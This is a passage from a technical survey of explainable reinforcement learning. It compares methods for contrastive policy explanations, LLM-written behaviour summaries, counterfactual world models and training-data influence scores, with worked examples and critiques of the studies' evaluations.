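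An analyst can avoid this by scaling the Q-values, then dividing them by a small constant before applying the softmax. With a constant of 0.1, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 0.28 on the scale from 0 to 1. The analyst still has to choose the constant, and Gajcin and colleagues list the hand-picked thresholds among the method's limitations. The analyst also has to choose the tolerances of 0.1 carefully. If Q-values run from −1,000 to 1,000, two agents can differ by almost 200 points and still count as valuing a state about equally.

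### Describing a policy change by regions

Outcome features describe where each policy ends up but not how the policies' actions differ along the way. Yao and colleagues include both when they compare a current policy, which the user already knows, with a proposed one. They aim for a statement of the form "when you reach this region, do A instead of B; then, in that region, do C instead of D; the result will be better, worse or unknown".

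The program builds the statement in four steps:

1. It labels each diverging state with the pair of actions involved, such as "east before, north now", and gives all other states the label 0.
2. It trains a classifier that predicts these labels with short and/or rules. Each rule defines a region, such as "$x$ between 0 and 0.1 and $y$ between 0.2 and 0.3".
3. It estimates the outcomes that the user has chosen, which need not be part of the reward, and puts a confidence interval around the new policy's result. If the old policy averages 4 and the interval for the new one is 5 to 7, it reports an increase. If the interval is 3 to 7, it reports that the difference is unknown.
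4. It follows the new policy from many starting states and notes which diverging regions each route passes through. A second classifier then groups starting states that have the same sequence of regions and the same change in outcomes.

In one test, an agent crosses a square map from the lower left to the right-hand edge. The user wants it to collect reward and also spend time in a horizontal band. The old policy enters the band and follows it east. The best policy the researchers found goes one step further north and travels above the band. The explanation consists of three changes: going north instead of east near the start, then going east instead of south in two later regions. The predicted result is more reward but less time in the band. Because the explanation gives both effects, and not only the reward, a reader can disagree with the trade-off.

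The last step of the procedure affects the length of the explanation. In a smaller test with eleven states, the policies differed in only two, yet the printed explanation has seven sentences because it describes most starting states separately. Merging the sentences for starting states with the same route and result would leave three.

### Training a policy whose changes are quick to describe

If the new policy differs from the old one in fifty regions, no wording will make the explanation short. Yao and colleagues therefore limit the differences during training. Every time the new policy departs from the old policy's most probable action, it pays a cost of 1, and the expected total per episode may not exceed a budget $\kappa$:

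$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}[a_t\neq a_{\text{old}}(s_t)]\Big]\le\kappa$$

In a small environment, a standard optimiser can solve this exactly. In a continuous one, the researchers start from a set of candidate policies, treat the regions where these differ from the old policy as the only states, and choose among the changes in those regions. The method can therefore combine the candidates' improvements, but it can't find an improvement in a region where no candidate differs from the old policy.

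The eleven-state test shows how the budget works. The new action gains about 1 point in one of the two changed states and 3 points in the other. Routes from two starting states pass through the 1-point change and routes from six pass through the 3-point change, so making both counts as eight changes over all starting states and gains about 20 points. A budget of six would allow only the 3-point change, for a gain of about 18 points.

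Under the reward and policy definitions in the paper's appendix, the old route on the map earns a return of about 10, rising to 15 with one change and 22 with two. The third change saves a single step, which carries a penalty of 0.001. A user who stops at two changes therefore loses almost no return and spends about five more steps in the band. But the explanation in the main text puts the third change one square earlier. In that case, the two-change route would turn south before a square worth 7 points and earn only about 15, so stopping at two changes would lose about a third of the return. Yao and colleagues say users may prefer the policy with $\kappa=2$ because it stays longer in the band, though it collects less reward.

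The budget limits the number of changed actions per episode, not the length of the explanation. A single rule such as "brake earlier behind lorries" could apply thirty times on one drive and count as 30 changes, while three unrelated rules that each apply once would count as 3. Treating whole regions as states reduces this mismatch. Yao and colleagues also compared their optimiser with policy iteration, a standard method that keeps improving a policy until it can't improve it further. Policy iteration found only some of the intermediate policies in the small test and none on the map, which is unsurprising because it isn't designed to stop early. Yao and colleagues did not test whether people understand the shorter explanations better.

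### Letting a language model write the summary

Templates and rules can express only the features someone has supplied. *From Actions to Words*, by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, presents SySLLM, which gives a language model a written record of the agent's behaviour and asks for a summary. SySLLM describes one policy at a time, and the paper leaves comparing policies in a summary for future work.

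A captioning program first translates every observation (such as a locked door ahead or a key to the left) and every action (such as "turn left") into text. The resulting record covers 50 episodes for the MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves through small rooms. The language model's prompt contains this record, a description of the environment and a list of things to look for. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.

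The model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes several candidates, and a second program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SySLLM then picks the candidate whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range, because candidates near the average tend to be too general and distant ones too specific. Because this step selects for typical content, it won't remove an error that appears in most of the candidates.

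To test SySLLM's accuracy, the researchers asked experts who had trained agents to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries, following the same instructions as SySLLM. They then split all the summaries into single points. SySLLM covered 84% of the experts' points on average, with half credit for partial matches, and the experts accepted 84% of SySLLM's points. All the experts rejected the claim that one agent often checks for walls in adjacent tiles. These figures are encouraging but probably somewhat too high, because the shared instructions steered the experts and SySLLM towards the same topics, and the experts judged many of the points only after reading them, when a plausible claim is easy to accept.

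In a separate study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the SySLLM summary to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding an agent's behaviour. Participants also had to match a summary, either text or video, to one of three short videos of different agents. The text and video groups did not differ significantly in accuracy for any of the three agents, although the text group was significantly more confident for one of them. With roughly 96 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference in accuracy of ten percentage points in either direction.

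### Why preference is weak evidence of accuracy

One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. The language model had only the record of observations, actions and rewards, so its reason was a guess that the participant could not check. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured preference and understanding separately. The agents in the study searched a building for victims and cleared rubble. A language model wrote the explanations, given either examples of the agent's behaviour or a path of rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent.

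The 29 participants had about 14 times the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move with the tree-based explanations, but they showed no significant preference for those explanations. They also couldn't reliably spot invented content, and some said in interviews that they had preferred an explanation even though they knew it did not fit the agent's strategy.

The errors came partly from GPT-4's bias towards explanations in which an agent in a rescue task goes straight for the rubble. When the agent was instead exploring every room first, and its current move fitted both strategies, GPT-4 identified the strategy in none of 20 cases without the tree and in 18 with it. Such errors are especially likely when comparing policies, because the policy of interest often doesn't behave as the task suggests.

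### Checking a summary against the trajectories

Many claims in a summary are easy to check. An earlier version of *From Actions to Words* prints a full summary of an agent that finds a key and unlocks a door, along with the prompt and test results:

| Claim in the summary | Recorded facts |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers 70 episodes | The researchers logged 50; 70 is the step limit in the prompt |
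| Successful episodes take about 15 to 25 steps | The average over 500 test episodes, including failures, was 20.25 |
| There is no evidence of the agent getting stuck | It failed to open the door in 7% of test episodes |
| The agent has a limited range of perception | It had the wide view; another agent had a view of only 3 × 3 squares |

Because of the last error, a reader comparing the two summaries would miss the main difference that the researchers built into the agents. The prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a warning that the agent might see only part of the grid. The summary of the short-sighted agent uses nearly the same words as the other, describing decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision".

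A less numerical claim, such as "it turns towards the nearest key", needs a definition before it can be checked. An analyst could take every step at which a key is visible and find the share after which the next few moves bring the agent closer to the nearest one. The analyst should calculate this share for both policies, using episodes that the language model did not see. If it is 80% for one and 79% for the other, the claim may be true of both, but it doesn't describe a difference between them.

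Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test a whole explanation at once in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They convert statements such as "I do this when the speed is low" into rules, measure how often the rules reproduce the recorded actions, and then let the rules control the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the rules matched 73% of the actions on average but earned only 17% of the highest score for that task. A few wrong pushes are enough to drop the pole. When comparing two policies, it would also help to test policy A's rules against policy B's recorded actions. If the rules match both policies' actions equally well, the explanation leaves out how the policies differ.

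Recorded behaviour can't settle claims about causes. If an agent always makes a pickaxe when it is near iron, the iron may be the cause or a coincidence. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that splits a draft explanation into single claims, edits the state and runs the policy again. If removing the iron leaves the action unchanged, the checker deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, the final text omits the claim or marks it as uncertain.

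The researchers tested this on three policies in Crafter, a survival game, with different rewards for finding diamonds, hoarding items and avoiding fights. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to make five predictions about what the policy would do in edited states, then running the policy to see which were correct. Explanations from a language model without tools scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of their predictions were correct. The best method without the checker got 20% right, compared with 46% with the checker. Asking the model to reflect on its draft and revise it gave only 18%, so the improvement came from running the policy.

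More than half of the predictions still failed after checking, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether people understood the policies better. The method also requires that the analyst can run the policy and edit the state. Comparing two policies takes twice as many runs, because the analyst has to make the same edit for both. If removing the iron changes both policies' actions in the same way, the iron doesn't explain why they differ.

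## Explaining why the agent did not act otherwise

Someone watching a single agent usually has no second policy to compare it with, only an idea of what the agent should have done. The expected behaviour may be one action, such as braking, or a plan, such as staying behind a lorry until the next exit. Since the agent did something else, an explainer has to work out what the expected behaviour would have led to.

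### Turning the question into a foil policy

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) explains why an agent did not act otherwise by simulating both its course of action and the alternative. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right. Part of the grid contains traps and a monster that moves towards the agent. The episode ends if the agent enters a trap or comes next to the monster. Each step carries a small penalty, a forest tile carries a slightly larger one, and the goal brings a large reward. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

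The agent works with coordinates and numerical rewards, which would explain its behaviour poorly to a user. A set of classifiers therefore translates each state into facts the user understands, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". A similar step translates actions into outcomes, which the developers mark as good or bad.

The program then builds a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

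$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ is what the agent learned, and $Q_I$ rewards the actions named in the question. The agent chooses from the combined values in its usual way, so it follows the request as far as the bonus outweighs its own estimates. A weight reduces the bonus with distance:

$$w(s_i,s_t)=e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state the user asked about, $s_i$ is a later state in the simulation, and $d$ is the distance between them. The function is a radial basis function, meaning that it depends only on distance from a centre, and it is used to return control gradually to the learned policy.

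Suppose that along the bottom row of the grid, going up has a Q-value of 10 and going right has a Q-value of 8. The full bonus for going right is 3, and $\sigma$ is two tiles.

| Tiles from the start | Weight | Bonus | Value of going right | Foil policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 | Right |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.34 | 10.34 | Right |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 9.10 | Up |

The foil policy turns upward after two tiles, although the user asked about going all the way to the wall. If the wall is five tiles away, $\sigma$ has to be about 7 for the bonus to last that long. An explainer that leaves $\sigma$ at a default value may therefore explain a different behaviour from the one the user asked about. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps, because the weight has fallen to about 0.0001 by then.

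The published formula scales the bonus by the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards. In this grid, up and right usually give the same immediate reward, so the bonus would be zero. To change the agent's choice, the bonus has to exceed the gap in Q-values, as it does at first in the table.

A model of the environment predicts the most likely next state step by step, first under the learned policy and then under the foil. The program translates both paths into sets of facts and compares them. Suppose the learned route goes through the forest and reaches the goal, while the foil route runs along a wall and ends beside the monster. Van der Waa and colleagues offer two ways to report the difference. One lists only the facts unique to the learned route, "forest" and "goal", and so omits the monster, probably the fact the user most needs. The other lists the facts unique to either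 route, including the monster. Both ignore quantity, so a route with one forest tile looks the same as a route with ten.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* objects that the most likely path can also be unrepresentative. In its taxi task, traffic gives each move a 10% chance of failing. The most likely path over ten moves has no delays, but about 65% of ten-move journeys have at least one.

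Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more to understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to those of single actions, and they liked ample information. The researchers warn that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial, because the best move in such a simple grid was usually obvious. The study recorded preferences and did not test whether anyone understood the agent better. The preference for ample information also fits poorly with the method, which uses contrast partly to keep explanations short.

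Users of this method still need someone to translate their question into bonuses. *TalkToAgent* hands this job to language models, which can substitute an action over a chosen period, modify the agent's behaviour to fit a description, or write a complete rule-based policy in code. If the user asks for more conservative control, the system smooths the agent's actions:

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

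If the agent would have switched a pump from 2 volts to 6, then with $\alpha=0.3$ the pump goes to 3.2 volts and then to 4.04 instead. This is a reasonable meaning of "conservative" for a pump, but probably less so for a car's brakes, because the same formula would make the car brake more gently in an emergency.

The researchers tested the system on four connected water tanks, where an agent controls two pumps to keep the lower two tanks at target levels. At one point, the level in one tank initially moved away from its new target. When asked for the opposite behaviour, the system ran a simulation in which this movement shrank at once, but a similar one in the other tank grew and overall control got worse. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. The researchers generated the questions themselves, so real users' wording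 may be harder to classify.

### What the agent expected when it learned

Simulation shows what would probably happen, which may differ from what the agent's Q-values assume. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record those assumptions during training. For each state and action, their program keeps a belief map $H(s,a)$, which holds the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, the program updates the map in the same way:

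$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ counts the current visit, $s'$ is the next state, $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value there, and $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. Multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing the results gives the Q-value. For example, if a taxi's map for driving south contains one pickup worth 10 points and six moves worth −1 point each, the Q-value without discounting is 4. Yau and colleagues prove that this sum equals the Q-value exactly throughout training when the agent stores its values in a table and both the table and the maps start at zero, because the two are equal at the start and each update changes them by the same amount.

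The record has to be made during training because different futures can produce the same Q-value. A value of 4 could also stand for a 5-point reward after one move. In the proof, an agent starts at a fork where the best reward at the end of either branch is 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take, so no one can tell from that value which branch it expects.

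This example does not fully support the paper's general claim that no later explanation can work, because someone with the full table of Q-values and an accurate map of the branches could still trace where each first action leads. The record matters more when the agent learned from misleading experience. In one test, a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of stored games learned to stop drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust on the next card. Simulating new games would not reveal this mistake, because the simulation would use the correct odds.

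To explain why the agent chose one action over another, Yau and colleagues subtract one action's map of expected state visits from the other's. The difference shows which states the agent expects to visit more often after one action than after the other. In a taxi task, one subtraction showed two separate, equally good routes, so the choice between them needed no further explanation. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

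The maps grow quickly with the size of the task. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 state-action pairs, so full maps for all the pairs take nine million numbers. For larger tasks a neural network can estimate the maps, but they are then no longer guaranteed to match the Q-values. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small tasks that are easy to draw.

A belief map also adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when they will happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* predicts the probability of each event at each future step. In one state of its taxi task, where the taxi can run out of fuel, the policy drives south rather than east. After a move south, the pickup is most likely at step 2 and the delivery at step 7, with a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. After a move east, the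 taxi refuels first, which takes longer and carries a comparable risk. From this contrast, an engineer can see why the policy chose south and that it accepts a high risk of failure. Unlike belief maps, these predictions can be learned after the policy is finished, but they then describe what that policy will do rather than what the agent assumed while learning.

### Watching the rejected action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which shows users the outcomes of both the agent's chosen action and an alternative. The method adapts the search for disagreements between two agents to a single agent. At each state in a simulated drive, the program forces the car to take the action with the second-highest Q-value, lets it follow its own policy for the rest of a seven-step clip, and then reloads the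 state and continues with the chosen action. The user sees the car on its actual path and a red outline that diverges from it along the alternative path.

The program chooses which clips to show by using the same last-state comparison as DISAGREEMENTS, but it does not rescale the values because they all come from one agent. Amitai and colleagues first tried picking states with a large difference in Q-value between the two actions. In many of those states, the car had a strong incentive to undo the forced action immediately, and the two videos looked almost the same.

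Two user studies tested COViz on three highway cars whose rewards gave different weights to changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. After watching four scenes per car, participants judged which of two reward components the car prioritized. The explanations were COViz videos, bars showing the Q-value for each reward component, or both together. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, who each saw one type of explanation. The second had 49, who each saw all three.

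| Explanation | Share correct, study 1 | Share correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving clips only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

COViz and the bars together did significantly better than either alone in both studies, while the two did not differ significantly from each other. COViz's videos show what the choice leads to, and the bars show which rewards favour it. The combination helped most with a car whose two strongest preferences, for changing lanes and for the rightmost lane, were hard to tell apart.

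The evidence for combining COViz with the bars is stronger than the evidence for COViz alone. The paper describes each question as a choice between two components, so guessing would score 0.5. It concludes that COViz and the bars each beat guessing, but this can only be true of these scores if participants had another option, such as "no preference". The combination may also have had an advantage because its bars covered both actions, while the paper's description suggests that the bars shown alone covered only the chosen one. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last and 57% ranked COViz first, the reverse of how accurately participants answered with each.

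Forcing one action also gives a limited foil. A car that brakes for a single step and then speeds up again shows little of what a cautious drive would have been like. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work. They use the second-best action because they assume it is the most relevant alternative, but the user may have expected something else. *D'BEAST* (2026) takes the foil from a driving policy that was trained without the agent's logged bad experiences, or without their penalties, and that fails where the agent succeeds.

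### Which parts of the image favour each action

An agent that plays from images may have chosen its action because of something on the screen, such as an approaching enemy. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionMask, which produces a separate map of the image for each available action. Each map scores every pixel from 0 to 1 for how much it supports that action.

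To train the maps, the program keeps the pixels that a map marks as important, replaces the rest with background, and shows the result to the agent, whose own network stays fixed. The training has three aims:

- The chosen action's map should make the agent choose that action again, and the other actions' maps should lead it away from that action.
- With the important pixels removed, the agent should have no preference, so that all actions become equally likely.
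- The maps should mark as few pixels as possible.

For each image, the maps for the actions not chosen only have to lead the agent away from the action it chose. The map for "jump" is trained to show what favours jumping using the images in which the agent jumped. The comparison therefore relies on fewer such images when the foil is an action the agent rarely takes.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five existing methods on six tasks: Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the shooting game VizDoom and a highway simulator. When the agents were given only the pixels that VisionMask marked, they repeated their original choice 87.8% of the time in VizDoom and 95.9% to 99.6% of the time in the other five tasks. VisionMask had the highest rate in every task. However, its training objective closely resembles this test, which gives VisionMask an advantage over methods that don't learn from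 the agent's responses.

A less direct test restores pixels to the image in order of importance and measures how quickly the agent's original action becomes probable again. VisionMask scored 67.6 in Super Mario Bros, compared with 49.0 for the best alternative, but only 25.8 compared with 25.6 on the highway. The scores also depend on the filler used for hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, replacing the background filler with black lowered the restoration score from 67.5 to 51.7, but improved the score on a companion test that removes pixels.

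Over 89% of the 63 participants in a user study said VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agents' decisions, but the study didn't ask them to predict an action or compare VisionMask with another method. The maps also don't show the consequences of actions. For example, they can show that an enemy on the left is a reason for Mario to jump rather than run, but not what would have happened if he had run.

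### What the world would have had to be like

People who use a robot often can't retrain it, but they may be able to move an object out of its way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) aims to show them what to change. A world model is a network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. It can predict what would have happened if the agent had taken the user's preferred action. The paper adds a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed it. The resulting picture is meant to show the situation in which the agent would have chosen the user's preferred action.

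The method builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and uses it to train a policy. The reverse model learns from the same recorded experience with the order of events reversed. Its training doesn't check whether the policy would choose the requested action in the predicted state, so an analyst should run the policy on that state to confirm that it does.

In the study, an agent had to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a small game world. The researchers deliberately trained it in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that it failed or worked inefficiently. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. To identify the cause of the problem, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened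 to it, so random guesses would be right about 6% of the time.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The group with the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. Unlike in the VisionMask study, participants had to find a correct answer, and the gain was large. But the task suited the method, because the agent had been trained in only one version of the kitchen. The generated picture largely showed that version, and the participant had to spot the difference. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens might expect many different things at the same point. Singh and colleagues suggest that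 changing the surroundings could be used to control the agent, but they did not test this.

### When the foil is unfamiliar

The outcome-based methods depend on a simulator or a learned model, and a learned model is least reliable for behaviour missing from its training data. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can fail in a task where an agent pushes a block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, the recorded experts nearly always move towards it. A world model trained on those records can learn to predict that the agent approaches the block, whatever action the user supplies. If the user asks why the agent didn't move away, the model may predict an approach for both actions, and an explainer would report that the choice made no difference.

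Nam and colleagues tested several kinds of world model on eight new versions of four tasks, which combined familiar states and actions in ways that were rare in training. The models consistently did worse on these versions. Their predictions were worse even when they were given the exact positions of objects, so poor vision wasn't the only cause. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that errors can grow further in long simulations, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. The survey adds that a model can pass ordinary accuracy tests and still rank two actions wrongly.

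The outcomes of foils, the actions the policy rejects, can be harder to predict even in a small task with deliberately varied training data. In the taxi task with fuel, average errors were tiny for both chosen and rejected actions, but the largest error in the predicted probability of a delivery was 0.12 after chosen actions and 0.44 after rejected ones. For the probability of a move, the largest errors were 0.28 and 0.78, respectively. For refuelling, the largest errors were slightly smaller after rejected actions.

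An accurate simulator solves only part of the problem, because the agent's own policy still chooses what to do after the forced action. If a car that always keeps right crashes after COViz puts it in the left lane, the crash shows how this car would behave there, but not that the left lane was a bad choice. To find out whether it was, an engineer could train another policy to use the left lane and compare the two policies.

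Chance can also distort the comparison. Suppose a boat steers north and a hidden current carries it 3 metres east of where the model expected. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot in general determine where another heading would have taken the boat in that same current, because the data never contain two actions under the same disturbance. An ordinary world model predicts the average over all currents, so it can't tell whether a poor outcome came from the agent's decision or from the current.

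The paper's correction starts from the observed result and adds the model's predicted difference between the two actions:

$$\hat z(a')=z_{\text{observed}}+\mu(a')-\mu(a)$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is the model's prediction for the action taken and $\mu(a')$ its prediction for the alternative. If the model expects the boat to travel 10 metres in whichever direction it steers, the corrected prediction for steering east is 13 metres east, because the current would still have added 3 metres. On four simulated systems, the uncorrected predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, and the corrected predictions explained 86–96%, with no retraining. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions under the same chance events during training to separate an action's effect from luck.

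The correction assumes that the disturbance acts separately from the action and that the outcome changes smoothly over a short step. It can fail when a worn motor delivers only part of each command, or when two objects collide, as in a driving agent's crash.

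## Tracing a change in behaviour to the training behind it

Suppose the highway car tailgates at the end of training but didn't at an earlier checkpoint. Its policy changed only through the updates in between, which depended on the experience the car had collected. Lipton's Difference Condition doesn't narrow the search for a cause, because every record of experience from that period is in the later car's history and not in the earlier one's. To find out which records mattered, an analyst needs a different foil, the policy that training would have produced without some of them.

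### Leaving out a group of experiences

The most direct method is to train again with some of the experience missing. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of stored trajectories and never collects its own. Removing one trajectory at a time would take too many training runs, so they remove similar ones together:

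1. A neural network that models sequences turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar embeddings.
3. The program combines the embeddings into a single one for the whole data set, and does the same for each version of the data with one group missing.
4. It trains a new policy on each incomplete version, using the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as for the original policy.
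5. To explain the original policy's action in some state, it checks what each new policy would do there. It keeps the groups whose removal changed the action most, and from these picks the one whose removal changed the data set's embedding least.

The highway car's slowing down in a certain state, for example, might be traced to a group of training trajectories that ended in rear-end collisions, because a car trained without them would have sped up there.

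| Task | Stored trajectories | Groups, each requiring an extra training run | Decisions that changed when one group was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with goals and lava | 60 | 10 | 2–14% |
| Seaquest | 717 | 8 | 90–94% |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 1,000 | 10 | No percentage, because its actions are continuous |

Many groups matched recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava, refilling the submarine's oxygen or taking long strides. In the grid, one decision to move right depended partly on trajectories far from the agent's position. The three tasks together took 28 extra training runs. The retrained policies can then be used to explain any number of decisions, but this much retraining would be impractical for a large language model.

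The Seaquest result is less informative than it looks. The game has 18 actions, so a policy that chose at random would differ from the original about 94% of the time, and the retrained policies differed nearly that often whichever group of trajectories was removed. On average, the original policy's Q-values for the old and new actions differed by less than 2 points, compared with a value of 86 for the starting state, so many of the changes were probably between almost equally good actions. The experiment needed a control, such as policies trained without a random group of trajectories of the same size. If these policies also changed nine decisions in ten, a changed action would be weak evidence about the effect of the particular trajectories removed.

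The final step can also determine which group a decision is attributed to. In the grid, two groups each changed 14% of decisions but received no attributions. Half of the attributions went to a group that changed 12% of decisions and whose removal altered the data set's embedding least.

In a small study, ten people who knew the grid chose the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. This measures agreement with human intuition, but the agent may have learned from other trajectories. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work and could not support its claim about people. They found only partial support for another claim, that training on less data lowers the estimated value of the starting state. The original tables also include exceptions to this claim, as two of the eight retrained Seaquest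 policies and three of the ten HalfCheetah policies gave higher estimates than the original policy.

Leaving out a group is harder when the agent collects its own data. If an engineer removes some of the highway car's early drives and restarts training, the car will drive differently from then on and collect different trajectories from those in the first run.

### Scoring records by their gradients

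*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by examining one round of training at a time. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then updates the policy on it. A record is one step from the batch and contains the state, the action, the reward and the agent's estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

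The analyst first chooses a target $f$, such as the log-probability of slowing down in a certain state. The gradient of $f$ lists how fast it would rise if each weight in the network increased slightly. The record's training objective $L$ has a gradient too, which gives the direction in which that record pushes the weights. The record's influence is the inner product of the two:

$$I_i=\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta,z_i)\rangle$$

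Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $z_i$ for the record. Take a network with only two weights, where the target's gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the record's is (0.4, 0.1). The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

$$0.5\times0.4+(-0.2)\times0.1=0.18$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, training on this record raises the target by about 0.0018. A record with a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2) would score −0.19 and lower the target by a similar amount.

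The score is therefore positive when the record supports the target and negative when the record works against it. This assumes that training maximises $L$. Most software instead minimises a loss, which reverses the record's gradient, so the product needs a minus sign.

Hu and colleagues used the method to study how a highway car learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from similar situations, with the car close behind another vehicle. Towards the end, most scores were near zero, and the top records showed no clear pattern beyond the original link between actions and advantages. An engineer could learn from this when the habit formed and which experiences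 formed it.

With a second target that approximates return, the method identifies records that hold back learning. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, many of the most harmful records had misleading advantage estimates. For example, a bad move had a positive estimate, so the update encouraged it. When the researchers replayed the game many times from the same state and action, the replays gave an advantage with the opposite sign for many of the harmful records.

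Hu and colleagues then filtered out harmful records in every round. Across several games and control tasks, this reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the benefit didn't come just from using less data. When they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, filtering cut total running time to about a quarter. The results for the games and control tasks somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried several filtering fractions and reported the best. Removing every record with a negative score often wasn't the best choice, probably because the effect of removing many records together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

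### Replacing return with a behaviour

Training on a record can raise an agent's return and also reinforce a bad habit. If the highway car follows another vehicle closely at high speed without incident, training on that record may increase both the car's return and its tailgating, so a filter based on return would keep the record.

Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the target with a behaviour measure $m$, which gives

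$$I_i=\langle\nabla_\theta m(\pi_\theta),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta,z_i)\rangle$$

If (0.5, −0.2) is the gradient of the tailgating measure, the record that scored 0.18 makes the car tailgate more, so a positive score no longer means the record is good for the agent. Unlike the probability of one action in one state, the measure can average over many close-range situations, so the scores depend less on any one of them. Adding up the scores in each round would show when training increased tailgating, and examining the highest-scoring records might show what they have in common.

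Rachum and colleagues have not tested this proposal. One check would be to compare the scores with the measured change in behaviour. Under plain gradient updates, the sum of the scores, scaled by the learning rate and batch size, should roughly equal the change in $m$. If tailgating rose by 0.12 between two checkpoints but the scaled scores sum to only 0.03, most of the rise is unexplained. Some mismatch is likely because PPO usually uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

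### Scoring whole answers from a language model

A single token from a language model often explains little. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score whole episodes, each consisting of a question and the model's reasoning and answer. They score each episode by its effect on how well the model predicts a set of worked solutions that people prefer. In every round, their method, I-PPO, discards episodes that push the model away from those solutions and gives more weight to the highest-scoring episodes.

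I-PPO was tested on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. It did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 settings. For the smallest model, the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems rose from 40.3% with ordinary PPO to 46.1% with I-PPO. Scoring took about 0.12 seconds per episode, but total training time fell because the method discarded more and more episodes as training progressed.

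According to the paper, the standard errors come from running each trained model five times. The significance tests therefore don't account for variation between training runs, and neither do those on Mendi and Bent's single runs.

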